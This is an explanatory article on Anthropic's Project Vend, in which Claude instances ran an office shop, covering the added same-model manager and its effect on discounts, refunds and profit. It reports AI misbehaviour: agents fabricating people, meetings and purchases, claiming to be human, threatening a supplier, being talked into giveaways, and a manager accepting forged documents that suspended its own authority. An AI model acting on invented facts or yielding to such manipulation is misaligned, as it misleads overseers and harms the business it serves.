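# Same-model manager and shopkeeper agents in Anthropic's Project Vend

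## The office shop and why it was given a manager

Project Vend is a trial in which the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let Claude, Anthropic's language model, run a small shop for Anthropic's office staff. It began in spring 2025 with a single AI agent, a model that can write replies and also act through software tools, for example to search the web, send messages or change a price. Later that year the organisers gave this shopkeeper a manager, which was another copy of the same model. This raises the question of whether a manager judges differently from a shopkeeper when both are the same model.

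According to Anthropic's own account of the trial's second phase, *Project Vend* (2025), the manager was mostly unsuccessful. It shared many of the shopkeeper's blind spots and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. A third agent, which ran a separate business selling custom T-shirts and other merchandise, was a more successful addition.

### From a simulation to a real fridge

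Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund run Andon Labs. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Reality*, they said that Anthropic was an early customer for their tests of dangerous capabilities in AI models. They also wanted a public test, and chose the business they thought would be simplest for an agent to run.

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) is a simulation that gave each of several language models $500 and a vending machine that cost $2 a day to operate. The model had to find suppliers, order by email, stock the machine and set prices, and its score was its net worth at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged about $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task. But some runs went very badly. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated goods as delivered before they had arrived, failed to stock the machine, announced that the business was closed,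 and then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI.

Simulated customers follow a formula, and the two founders wanted to see what real ones would do. They asked Anthropic for a spot in its San Francisco office because a machine on the street would probably have attracted vandals. They told Latent Space that they reused almost all of the simulation's code and had a first version working in about three days.

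Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the June 2025 report on the first phase, describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some stackable baskets on top and an iPad for self-checkout. Staff wrote to the shopkeeper, nicknamed Claudius, on the workplace messaging service Slack. If someone asked for Swedish candy, for example, Claudius would search for the product, email wholesalers, and quote a price. If the customer accepted, Claudius would place the order and ask Andon Labs for physical help, and a person would carry the candy to the fridge. Claudius would then message the customer to come and pay. Andon Labs also played the wholesaler, without telling Claudius, and the email tool could not reach the outside world.

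### What made a model into a shopkeeper

Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. (Petersson called it Sonnet 3.5 when he spoke to Latent Space, but Anthropic identifies it as 3.7 in both of its reports.) A model like this consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers set during training. They stay fixed while the model is in use, so the shop's losses could not change them. Anthropic did not train a special model for shopkeeping, so Claudius priced the tungsten cubes using the same weights that served every other user of Sonnet 3.7.

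An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and history. Claudius was an instance that ran for about a month. An operator can easily start a second instance on the same weights, with different instructions that give it another name and job.

The instance's instructions come mainly in the system prompt, a standing text that it reads before anything else. From the first day, Claudius's prompt described it as the owner of a vending machine and gave it the task of generating profits by stocking popular products. It would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The prompt also covered practical points, such as how many items fitted in a slot and that Andon Labs charged by the hour for physical work but nothing for questions.

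A month of Slack messages and orders is too long to fit in a model's context window, which is the text it can take into account at one time. The agent loses anything outside the window unless it has stored it somewhere, so Claudius had tools for saving and looking up notes on things like balances and expected cash flow. In the simulation, the window held the last 30,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the agents also had a scratchpad and searchable storage.

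Backlund and Petersson checked whether forgetting caused the worst runs and found no clear correlation between the failures and the moment when the context window filled up. In the later interview with Latent Space, Backlund instead recalled very full context windows crashing the models. The paper is the better guide to what they measured, and on its evidence a longer memory alone would not have prevented the failures.

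Scaffolding is everything built around a model's weights to make an agent (prompts, tools, notes, procedures). Claudius had little of it in phase one. It had web search, email, notes, Slack and control of the checkout prices, but no system for keeping track of customers and what it had promised them. In June Anthropic judged that many of the shop's mistakes very likely came from having too little scaffolding.

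### How the shop lost money

Claudius did parts of the job well. When someone asked for the chocolate milk brand Chocomel, it quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods, and it took up an employee's idea of a pre-order service. Staff almost immediately tried asking it for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances, and it refused. The model could hold firm against requests its training had marked as dangerous, but these did not include requests for discounts.

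The best-known losses began when an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a dense and expensive metal, and others followed with orders of their own. Claudius quoted prices for these "specialty metal items" without doing any research, so it sold products that could have carried a high margin for less than it had paid. It also passed up a customer's offer of $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, replying that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3.00 for Coke Zero beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

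Staff also talked Claudius into handing out many discount codes over Slack, and it let other customers use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. In Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of Anthropic's video about the trial, one employee describes telling Claudius that they were Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a 10% discount code to pass on to followers. After someone used the code for an expensive purchase, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Other staff soon claimed to be influencers too.

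The most telling case is the staff discount. Claudius offered Anthropic employees 25% off, and one of them asked why that made sense when employees were 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and, after more discussion, announced that it would simplify its prices and abolish discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius had been told about the problem and had stated the right conclusion, so ignorance does not explain the relapse. Anthropic does not say whether the plan had dropped out of Claudius's context window or the next friendly request had outweighed it. It reports only that Claudius did not reliably learn from such mistakes, and that learning and memory were substantial challenges in this version.

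Anthropic published a chart of the shop's net value but did not state the total loss in its text. The chart runs from 13 March to 17 April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*, and Anthropic attributes the steepest drop to the purchase of a large batch of metal cubes that Claudius then priced below cost. Other figures are second-hand. Inc. reported a fall from roughly $1,000 to around $770, and Futurism cites a report in The New Yorker that the tungsten sale reduced the shop's net worth by 17 percent in a single day. These sums are small, and a few bad deals could account for most of them. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, said in CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* that a colleague had tricked Claudius out of $200 by claiming it had already promised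 a discount.

The customers were not typical either. They worked at the company that makes Claude, and many of them tried to make Claudius misbehave. When the first report appeared, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison wrote in *Project Vend* that he instantly thought of gullibility, and of whether the staff could be trusted not to trick the machine. Customers in an ordinary lunchroom would have tested Claudius less. But Claudius made its mistakes with the Irn-Bru and the Coke Zero without being tricked.

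Anthropic tentatively attributes the giveaways to how it trains Claude. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers train it further to be a helpful assistant that tries to satisfy requests. That suits most users, but in a shop it gives every customer an advantage over the shopkeeper. As a speaker in the video transcribed by Learning Library put it, "Claudius just wants to help you out." Petersson had hoped for something closer to an entrepreneur, who hears a request for a product and waits to see whether five other people ask for it too. He told Latent Space that he instead got an assistant that fetched whatever anyone asked for.

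Sonnet 3.7 is an old model now, and its successors may not share its failings as a shopkeeper. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying that six months after installation the machine was doing so well that it had started to become boring, though as a founder he was judging his own product. The same article describes a newer Andon agent, which about 25 Fortune journalists tested with many simultaneous orders. The agent refused their requests for firearms and marijuana and rejected a forged letter on hotel stationery, but it also recorded items as bought when it had not bought them. That error closely resembles the one that ruined the simulated business in early 2025.

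### The identity episode

For about a day, from 31 March to 1 April 2025, Claudius repeatedly made false claims about events and about itself. On the first afternoon it described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where no such person worked. When a real Andon employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to look for other restocking services. Overnight it claimed to have signed its original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the cartoon family in The Simpsons. By the morning it was promising to deliver orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry parcels, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

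The episode continued despite these corrections and ended only after Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Claudius then recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic security that never took place. According to the notes, it learned there that someone had modified it to believe it was a person, as a joke. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled staff and went back to selling snacks.

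This is an example of drift, in which an agent that has been running for a long time moves away from its role and the facts without being told to. Anthropic could not identify the trigger. It conceded that the setup had been somewhat deceptive, since Claudius believed it was communicating by email when its messages went through Slack, but it did not claim that this was the cause. Claudius kept notes to preserve reliable information past the limit of its context window, but in this case they included an invented meeting. An agent that consulted them afterwards, whether Claudius or a colleague, would have found the meeting recorded alongside the stock levels and the cash balance.

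Claudius had no AI colleague at the time, so we cannot tell from the episode whether a second agent would have stopped the drift or joined in. Anthropic warned in the same report that such episodes could have cascading effects in an economy with many AI agents, especially if agents built on similar models tend to go wrong for similar reasons.

### Why the founders added a manager

In June 2025, Anthropic proposed firmer prompts, structured reflection on how the business was doing, better search tools and software for tracking customers. It did not propose a supervisor. It also thought that developers might eventually train a model specifically for business, rewarding sound decisions and discouraging the sale of heavy metals at a loss.

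Andon Labs and Anthropic later tried several of these and also added a manager. Petersson told Latent Space that they did so because Claudius "wasn't really prioritizing financials". People asked for free items, he said, and a helpful assistant's natural answer was yes. So the founders made a second agent to keep track of the first, and prompted it "super hard" to be "super capitalistic" and always put profit first. They named it Seymour Cash and made it chief executive. Anthropic's December report gives much the same account, saying that the manager was meant to put Claudius under more pressure to perform and to curb its indiscriminate discounts and free items. CBS News likewise reported that the manager was there to help keep Claudius from ruining the business.

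A further motive appears in the video transcript from Learning Library, where a speaker says that the team had misjudged how bad the agents were at spotting what was weird, and that some division of labour seemed likely to help. Claudius would talk to the customers while Seymour Cash looked after the long-term health of the business.

Claudius's system prompt already included an instruction to make a profit, so the manager did not introduce a new goal. The founders hoped that a second copy of the model, with a harsher prompt and no direct contact with the people asking for favours, would stick to the goal that the first copy kept abandoning.

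## How one model was given three jobs

Phase two of Project Vend had three agents. Claudius kept running the shop, Seymour Cash supervised it, and Clothius designed and ordered custom merchandise. Anthropic relied on role assignment, which means giving instances of one model different work through their prompts, tools and powers, without changing the weights. It did not train a new model to be a shopkeeper, and it mentions no special training for the other two jobs.

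Agents like these work in a loop. The software around the model sends it a text containing the system prompt, descriptions of the tools and the recent messages. The model answers with a message or a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. The first shop reused the code of the Vending-Bench simulation, which Petersson said had the most standard version of this loop in *Autonomous Organizations*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. If the agent went a step without using a tool, it received an automatic reminder to continue its mission.

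The model uses its weights to calculate how likely each possible next word is, given the text so far. Two instances with the same weights and the same text calculate the same probabilities. Their replies can still differ because the software usually picks among the likely words partly at random. This randomness does not make one instance stricter than the other, so any lasting difference between Claudius and Seymour Cash had to come from the text each one read and the tools each could use.

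### Claudius and its new tools

Claudius's basic task probably stayed the same. The Wall Street Journal's newsroom ran its own machine for three weeks from mid-November 2025. Its article on the trial, which To Vima republished, quotes instructions to "generate profits by stocking the machine with popular products". The wording is almost identical to the phase one prompt, but it may come from the start of the trial, when the newsroom used the phase one setup.

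Anthropic gave Claudius much better tools, most of them meant to address mistakes from the spring. New software kept records of customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item, so it could see when a price would lose money. Claudius also had a web browser for checking prices and delivery times, and it could create payment links to collect a customer's money before ordering. It could set itself reminders and make feedback forms. Anthropic also changed the prompts. When someone asked for a new product, Claudius now had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools before quoting them.

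Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that the agent was also given a memory system, which supplied background on the person it was chatting with. He said the chat had become a social activity at every company with a machine, and the agent needed to remember people to be fun to talk to. The memory system may have made it even harder for the shopkeeper to refuse friendly customers, which it already had trouble doing.

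Claudius could not pay for anything, because Anthropic withheld a payment interface so that a person would always check a purchase first. The balance Claudius saw was an entry in Andon Labs' database, not a real bank account. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that his team was lenient about purchases but would not buy, for instance, a $6,000 titanium cube for an agent that someone had badly manipulated. People therefore had the final say on spending, above both Claudius and its manager, so when a bad purchase didn't go through, it was not necessarily the manager who stopped it.

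Anthropic added no new safeguards against manipulation, such as programs that screen messages for tricks. Graham also told the Journal that the model in the trial had fewer guardrails than the models ordinary Claude users get. It is unclear from the article whether he meant the model's training or the software around it.

### One Claudius, several instances

In phase one, a single instance of Claudius dealt with everybody. Backlund told Latent Space that customers had a very bad experience when, say, ten Slack threads were open at once, because the agent had to jump between orders and research as messages came in. For phase two, the founders ran several branches of Claudius in parallel. Each branch had a context more specialised for its own thread, but they shared some memory, so customers still felt they were talking to one agent.

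"Claudius" thus became the name of a group of instances with different recent histories. Backlund did not say what the shared memory contained. If a promise to a customer was never saved there, the other branches would have had no record of it.

Branching may also have limited the spread of false beliefs. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that when Claudius came to believe it was human that spring, the belief began in a conversation with Backlund and spread to its simultaneous conversations with customers. With separate branches, such a belief could have spread only through their shared memory.

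Two branches of Claudius could answer the same request differently just because they had read different conversations. A single disagreement between Seymour Cash, the manager, and one branch would therefore not show that the manager's role had given it different judgment. The manager would have to differ from the branches consistently and in the direction its job required. Neither Anthropic nor Andon Labs has published a comparison that tests this.

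### The manager's powers

Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that the founders prompted the manager to "build a vending empire" and to be like an "evil, super efficient CEO". The swagger of its messages therefore came at least partly from these instructions.

Anthropic gave Seymour Cash a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a method companies use to pair a goal with figures for measuring it. Seymour Cash could set Claudius a target of selling 100 items in a week, for example, or of making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back through a Slack channel for the agents, where the two also discussed business strategy.

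Anthropic published one message in which the manager used this position. Seymour Cash praised Claudius for $408.75 of revenue that day and reminded it of a $15,000 target for the third quarter. It told Claudius to get the chief executive's approval for all financial decisions and not to price anything below a 50% margin. If margin has its usual meaning of profit as a share of the selling price, a drink that cost $1 had to sell for at least $2. Seymour Cash also reported revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap was $63.55 too low, a small error in figures that were a large part of the manager's job to track.

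These rules were written in a message, and Anthropic does not describe any software that blocked a price until Seymour Cash had approved it. So the manager's authority may have depended on Claudius following the rules.

Some evidence suggests that it did comply. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers a deployment in which a chief executive agent supervised two agents that ran daily operations. After months of operation, Andon Labs had not seen either agent try to overrule or bypass the chief executive's decisions. The structure matches the Anthropic shop, and the published excerpts come from Claude 4 Sonnet, which Anthropic calls Sonnet 4.0. But Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of different companies, and it did not say which one this was.

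Approval often involved a discussion. Graham told CBS News that Claudius and Seymour Cash negotiated and eventually settled on a price to offer the employee. Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius could argue for a discount by describing a customer's difficult situation. Seymour Cash's only information about a case might therefore have come from the agent requesting the discount. Anthropic does not say whether Seymour Cash could check the customer records or purchase costs.

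The manager could also act without going through Claudius. In the private chat that the Journal's reporter could read, Seymour Cash wrote that it had stopped a free promotion and was waiting for sales. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's diagram of the setup, which shows Seymour Cash at the top with Slack links to Claudius, Clothius and the human employees. The design therefore did not fully shield the manager from the people who wanted favours, although many of their requests reached it through Claudius.

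### The merchandise maker

Merchandise was one of the most common requests, so the founders gave it to a separate agent, Clothius. It had tools for placing a customer's chosen image on an object, such as a T-shirt or a hat, and ordering it. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to the clear separation between its role and Claudius's.

Clothius and Claudius were separated by product, so Clothius could do its job well without ever disagreeing with Claudius. Seymour Cash, however, had to consider the same discounts as Claudius and, at least sometimes, reach the opposite conclusion.

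| | Claudius | Seymour Cash | Clothius |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Job** | Sell food, drinks and requested items | Supervise Claudius and protect profits | Design and order custom merchandise |
| **Model** | Sonnet 4.0, later Sonnet 4.5 | Same model as Claudius | Not listed separately; phase two used Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5 |
| **Instructions** | Make a profit with popular products; research prices and delivery times before quoting | Put profit first and "build a vending empire" | Unpublished |
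| **Tools** | Customer records, inventory system, browser, payment links, reminders, feedback forms | Tool for setting objectives and measuring results | Design and ordering tools |
| **Powers** | Quote prices and take orders, but not pay for purchases | Set targets; approve or refuse financial decisions | Make and order products to customers' specifications; limits unpublished |
| **Information** | Customer and supplier records, purchase costs, some memory shared between branches | Revenue figures and Claudius's reports; access to other records unpublished | Customers' specifications; the rest unpublished |
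| **Talked to** | Staff, Seymour Cash, Andon Labs | Claudius, Clothius, staff | Customers, Seymour Cash |

### What Anthropic has not published

Anthropic says that Claudius and Seymour Cash were the same underlying model, but their prompts are much harder to compare. Anthropic published an excerpt from Claudius's system prompt for phase one, but none for the three agents in phase two. Most of what we know about the manager's prompt comes from the founders' descriptions in interviews, so we cannot tell whether it explained when to refuse a discount or only told the agent to be tough.

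Anthropic also hasn't published the full logs, only some totals and a few memorable exchanges. Backlund told Latent Space that his team skims the messages, occasionally has models go through them, and is probably missing some things, so even the organisers may not know how typical the published exchanges are.

There is no full timeline. Anthropic's chart of the shop's performance marks some changes, including the customer records and the new machines in New York and London, but its text does not give the dates when the manager started or Sonnet 4.5 took over. The message about a third-quarter target suggests that Seymour Cash was running at some point between July and September 2025.

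Anthropic says it kept adjusting the setup throughout, so the two phases were not completely separate. It introduced newer models, better tools, stricter procedures and a manager within the same few months, so it is impossible to tell from the shop's profits alone what the manager contributed. The Journal's trial has a similar problem, because its newsroom went from Sonnet 3.7 without a manager to Sonnet 4.5 with one in a single step.

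### Different jobs and different judgment

Seymour Cash had a different function from Claudius, since it set targets and ruled on requests while Claudius served customers. But it had distinct judgment only if it decided differently than Claudius would have on the same information, and in a way its role as manager called for.

In one exchange in the Andon Labs report, the chief executive agent performed a manager's function by approving a plan, but its reply contained no assessment of its own. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent announced that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month "with zero risk" and promised a proposal within two hours. The chief executive agent repeated the $500 and the zero risk, praised the two-hour timeline and told the operations agent to go ahead.

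The same report also gives some reason to think a role could change a model's decisions. Another agent running on Claude 4 Sonnet held a "Happy Hour", offering everything, including a Tesla Cybertruck, for $1. When someone asked whether this was financially viable, the agent wrote to Andon Labs that goods costing about $493,345 had brought in $40. It ended up cancelling the orders, although its weights were the same as before the question. Andon Labs found more generally that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counteract customers' attempts to exploit it. A manager that reliably asked such questions might therefore judge better than the shopkeeper, even though both were the same model.

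Three tests can show whether Seymour Cash did this. One is whether it refused what Claudius would have granted. The most useful cases are those where Claudius argued for a favour that would lose money. A raw count of refusals is weaker evidence, because a manager that refused at random would also stop some bad deals. Approvals do not always count against the manager, since a refund for an order that never arrived may be good business. The need for approval may also have led Claudius to drop some requests before the manager saw them. The manager's presence would then have helped the shop without showing anything about its judgment.

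Another test is whether the manager caught mistakes that Claudius missed. This test is fair only if the manager could have found the mistake. If Claudius reported a sale but left out that the price was below cost, the manager may have failed to object only because it lacked that figure. If both agents had the same facts and neither caught the mistake, that is better evidence that they shared a blind spot. The manager could also pass by looking up something Claudius had not checked, which it could do with the same weights as Claudius.

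The remaining test is whether, when Claudius drifted, the manager kept to the business or brought the conversation back to it without a person stepping in. The agents' Slack channel made this difficult, because the manager based each reply on text that included Claudius's messages. Andon Labs also used oversight agents, which read short, overlapping stretches of messages and reported obvious misbehaviour without joining the conversation. These agents saw too little of the context to verify many of the claims they read. Seymour Cash could follow the business for longer, but it had to judge Claudius while talking to it.

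## What the manager approved and refused, and what that did to profit

Anthropic reports that Seymour Cash denied over one hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient financial treatment of customers. It approved about eight times as many, so it refused roughly one in nine.

These refusals are the best evidence that the manager's judgment sometimes differed from the shopkeeper's. In phase one, Claudius had nobody to ask and granted many such favours. But some refusals may not reflect a disagreement, because Seymour Cash had told Claudius to get approval for all financial decisions, and Claudius may have passed on requests it did not support. Anthropic has not published the refused requests, so it is unclear whether Seymour Cash stopped plausible requests that would have lost money or mostly turned down demands so unreasonable that Claudius would have refused them too.

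The approvals are also hard to interpret. The two agents sometimes negotiated over a price, and Anthropic does not say how it counted compromises. If a customer wanted half off and got 10% off, that may count as an approval, although the manager had refused most of the discount. A good manager would also approve most requests if most were reasonable. But Anthropic, which had access to the requests, presented the approvals as a failing of the manager.

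### Why discounts fell so far

After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. The manager's refusals alone do not easily explain this. If Claudius had asked for as many discounts as it used to give, and the manager had refused one in nine, the number of discounts would have fallen by only 11%.

Seymour Cash may have been much stricter about discounts than about anything else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Claudius asked for 125 discounts and the manager refused 100. If Claudius would have granted all 125 by itself, the manager would have cut discounts by 80%, and nearly all of the 800 or so approvals would have been for refunds, store credits and free items. In that case the manager would have applied a different standard from Claudius, at least to discounts.

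Most of the discounts may instead have disappeared before they reached the manager, perhaps because Claudius proposed fewer once it needed approval. Anthropic also says that better prompts helped curb Claudius's unwise discounts and that customers had begun to tire of pressing for deals. Both changes would have led to fewer discounts even without a manager.

A breakdown of the requests by type would resolve much of this uncertainty, but Anthropic has published only the overall ratio and the approximate changes. It has not said how many discounts, free items, refunds or credits there were before and after the manager arrived, how long the compared periods were, or how many sales each included.

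The number of sales matters because the shop was growing. It gained a second machine in San Francisco and new ones in New York and London, and more sales normally bring more refunds. If sales had tripled, three times as many refunds would mean the shop was refunding the same share of sales as before. The fall in discounts would then be even larger relative to sales.

The counts also don't measure how much money the shop gave up. Anthropic reported in June that the free items in phase one ranged from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube, so halving the number of giveaways could have saved very little or a lot, depending on which ones stopped.

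### What the refunds could cost

Discounts fell, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic says that Seymour Cash used refunds and credits in place of discounts, and that the shop gave up the revenue entirely with both.

For example, if an item costs the shop $10 and sells for $20, a 25% discount cuts the shop's profit from $10 to $5. If the shop instead refunds the full price and the customer keeps the item, it gives up $20, as much as four such discounts, and loses $10 on the sale.

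Unlike a refund, store credit lets the shop keep the customer's money, but the shop later hands over another $20 worth of goods, which cost it $10. If the customer would have bought those goods anyway, the shop gives up $20 in revenue, as it would with a refund. Otherwise it loses only the $10 it paid for them.

The table applies the reported changes to this $20 item. It assumes that every discount was 25%, that every refunded customer got the full price back and kept the item, and that customers would otherwise have paid full price.

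| Concession | Revenue given up each time | Reported change in number | Effect on revenue given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25% discount** | $5 | Down about 80% | $4 less for each earlier discount |
| **Free item** | $20 | Halved | $10 less for each earlier free item |
| **Full refund** | $20 | Tripled | $40 more for each earlier refund |
| **$20 store credit** | $20 | Doubled | $20 more for each earlier credit |

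Counting only discounts and refunds, the manager's effect on profit depends on how many of each the shop gave before the manager arrived. If it had been giving 100 discounts and 10 refunds, it would now save $400 on discounts and give up an extra $400 in refunds, leaving profit unchanged. With 5 earlier refunds, it would be $200 better off, and with 20, it would be $400 worse off. Anthropic's figures are therefore consistent with the manager either saving or losing the shop money.

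The shop may also have owed some of these refunds, for example because an order never arrived or the wrong item turned up. Some of the increase in refunds may have come from the new payment links rather than the manager's generosity. Customers now often paid before Claudius ordered, and the shop has to refund a prepaid order that falls through, whereas it can simply cancel an unpaid one. Such a refund costs the shop less than the one in the example, because the customer does not keep any goods. Anthropic does not separate the refunds that the shop owed from those it gave as favours.

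### How a refusal turned into an exception

Backlund told Latent Space that a typical discussion between the two agents began with Seymour Cash acting as a tough chief executive who kept track of the margins. Claudius would reply that a customer was in a difficult situation and ought to get a discount, and Seymour Cash would agree to make an exception. As they kept talking, their views would eventually converge.

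At the start of these discussions, the manager took a stricter position than Claudius, as its prompt called for. It gave up that position when Claudius pushed back, so the customer got roughly what Claudius had wanted. The manager's opening messages alone would therefore make it seem stricter than it was.

The pleading may have worked because Claudius gave a specific reason for being kind to a specific person, and the cost to the shop was usually small. Only the manager argued for the shop in the conversation. Each exception also stayed in the agents' Slack channel, where it could serve as a precedent for the next request. This last point is an inference from how the agents worked, since neither Backlund nor Anthropic has published a complete exchange of this kind.

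Petersson's own hypothesis is that the two agents are still helpful assistants "deep down", however strongly they are prompted to be something else. When they talk to each other for a few hours, their context windows fill up with their own messages instead of outside information, and they revert to the behavior they were trained for. This fits the agents' overnight conversations better than it fits a discount request, which might take only a few messages. In a short exchange, the training alone might be enough to make the manager agree, since saying yes is the helpful answer whether the request comes from a customer or a colleague.

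The Wall Street Journal's trial is a case the organisers did not select. After a week with the phase one setup, the newsroom switched to the version with a manager, Seymour Cash, which ended the free promotion. According to the Journal's article in To Vima, Claudius went back to rejecting price cuts and special requests, and this worked for a while. Then a reporter gave Claudius forged documents in which a board suspended all for-profit vending and the manager's power to approve decisions. Claudius told Seymour Cash, which accepted the suspension after the two discussed it, and everything in the machine became free again.

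Claudius was strict for a while after the manager arrived, but it had also been strict at first without one. In the first week, when only a handful of colleagues were in the Slack channel, it followed the rules closely. Its resistance weakened after the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, one of whom needed more than 140 messages to talk it into a free-for-all. It gave way under pressure with the manager in place too, and it is unclear whether the manager made it hold out any longer.

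### The "Q3 Mission" message

Seymour Cash's message with the third-quarter target, the "Q3 Mission", gives a rare view of how it did its job. Most of the figures are consistent. Revenue of $2,649.20 is indeed 17.7% of the $15,000 target. The day's revenue of $408.75 was 208% of the daily target, which was therefore about $197.

The exception is the remaining gap, which should have been $12,350.80, not $12,287.25. The lower figure would be right if revenue so far had been $2,712.75, so Seymour Cash may have used a different total or miscalculated. Anthropic has not published Claudius's reply, so we don't know whether Claudius noticed the error. The error was harmless, equal to about a third of a day's sales target.

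The choice of revenue as the target matters more, because revenue is the money from sales before subtracting the cost of the goods. A shop that buys an item for $10 and sells it for $9 has lost a dollar but is $9 closer to its revenue target. Seymour Cash gave no profit figure in the message, although the founders had prompted it to put profit first.

Seymour Cash's rule against pricing anything below a 50% margin does deal with this problem. If Claudius had followed it on every sale, $15,000 of revenue would have left at least $7,500 after paying for the goods. But the rule is hard to combine with discounts. The $20 item in the earlier example has a margin of exactly 50%, and a 25% discount cuts its price to $15 and its margin to a third. Claudius would have to charge at least $26.67 before the discount to stay within the rule. So unless Claudius was pricing well above the limit, Seymour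 Cash could approve a discount only by breaking its own rule.

Refunds and store credits don't change prices, so the rule did not cover them. A manager that followed the rule literally could refuse a small discount and then approve a refund that cost four times as much. That would lead to fewer discounts and more refunds, which is the pattern in Anthropic's figures. We can't tell whether this happened, because it's unclear how long the rule was in force or how Seymour Cash applied it.

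The message also gave Claudius one priority, monitoring tungsten quotes for "urgent service recovery". In business, "service recovery" means making amends to a customer after something goes wrong, often with a refund or credit. Seymour Cash did not explain what had gone wrong or what Claudius should offer. But if it was using the term in the usual sense, the most pressing task it gave the shopkeeper was to placate customers who wanted tungsten, the product that had caused the worst losses in phase one.

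### What made the shop profitable

The shop's results improved. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chart of weekly profits from March to December 2025 shows heavy losses in April and May and consistent profits from October onwards. Anthropic says that weeks with a negative profit margin were largely eliminated as the second phase went on, but acknowledges that the business could not yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular items. Anthropic does not state the total profit in its text, or say whether the figures include Andon Labs' labour and the cost of running the models.

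The timing does not clearly show that the manager caused the shop's recovery, some of which probably came earlier. The heaviest losses were over by the end of May, and Anthropic said in its first report, in late June, that Andon Labs had already given Claudius more advanced tools and that these had made it more reliable. Seymour Cash was running at some point between July and September, but the shop did not make steady profits until October.

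The requirement to check prices and delivery times is a better candidate. In phase one, Claudius tended to answer requests immediately with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In phase two, its prompt required it to look up both with its research tools first. This made prices higher and waits longer, but more realistic. Anthropic counts this requirement among the changes with the greatest impact.

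It makes sense that getting the price right at the start would matter more than a strict manager. A shop that quotes $8 for an item that costs $10 loses $2 on every sale, even if the manager refuses every discount. The initial price was especially important because Claudius was slow to correct its prices. In phase one it raised a price because of high demand only once, when it put up Sumo Citrus, a type of mandarin, from $2.50 to $2.95.

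Anthropic concludes that "bureaucracy matters" because procedures and checklists give an organisation a kind of memory. Claudius needed one, as its quick return to discount codes in phase one had shown. The new instruction to look up a price before quoting it probably worked better than the original one to make a profit because it was more specific. An agent can follow it without having to work out for itself that a particular discount is a bad idea.

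The manager could have given Claudius such an instruction, and its rule about margins was a step in that direction. But even that rule, the manager's most useful, depended on the other changes. Neither agent could calculate a margin without knowing what the goods had cost, and Claudius got that information from the new inventory system and its own research.

The newer models and better prompts probably helped too, and the separate merchandise business made its own profits. Anthropic does not report running any of its machines without the manager for comparison.

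Customers also grew tired of pressing the shop for deals, which Anthropic mentions as one thing that helped. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, a commentary from a financial news outlet, goes further. It says that the manager helped Claudius give away less, but then suggests that the shop may have become profitable only because customers had tired of asking. It offers no further evidence.

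The newsroom trial gives some support to the idea that the profits at Anthropic came from the attacks dying down. The Journal's journalists were new to the game and keen to win it, and they got everything for free within about two weeks of the manager's arrival. Their shop had a manager and Sonnet 4.5, as the Anthropic shop did by the end of phase two, but its customers had not spent months getting bored. However, Anthropic had invited the journalists to test the system, and they put it under more pressure than ordinary customers would. Their success shows that the newer setup could still fail badly under attack, but not that the drop in attacks was the only source of the profits, because better pricing would have helped with every customer who simply wanted a snack.

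Anthropic says that the attempt to apply pressure from above was not much help and might even have been a hindrance, and that the business may have started to make money in spite of the manager. That would be true only if the extra refunds and credits cost more than the manager saved by refusing requests and discouraging others. This is possible, but the published figures are not enough to establish it.

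Anthropic's video about the trial gives a more favourable account. In the transcript from Learning Library, a speaker says that the business stabilised after the new agents were introduced and their underlying architecture was changed. Together, these changes seem to have reduced the losses, so that the shop made "a modest amount of money" in the second part of the experiment. Learning Library goes further in its summary, saying that adding a supervisor and reorganising the agents made a failing experiment profitable. But the new agents included the merchandise maker as well as the manager, and the speaker doesn't separate their effects from those of the other changes. A speaker in the video later suggests that a chief executive and a store manager who were both Claude were "just too similar".

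The video and the written report conflict less than they first appear to. The video reports that the shop improved after a group of changes that included the manager, while the written report tries to assess the manager separately and gives it little credit. The written report is more useful here because it gives figures for the manager's decisions. Based on those figures, Seymour Cash probably prevented some bad deals, but better pricing contributed more to the shop's recovery.

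Backlund later told Latent Space that Claudius, now running on a newer Sonnet model, had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. He said the arrangement of a strict manager holding back a generous shopkeeper was therefore "not needed as much anymore".

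## Whether the manager caught the shopkeeper's mistakes

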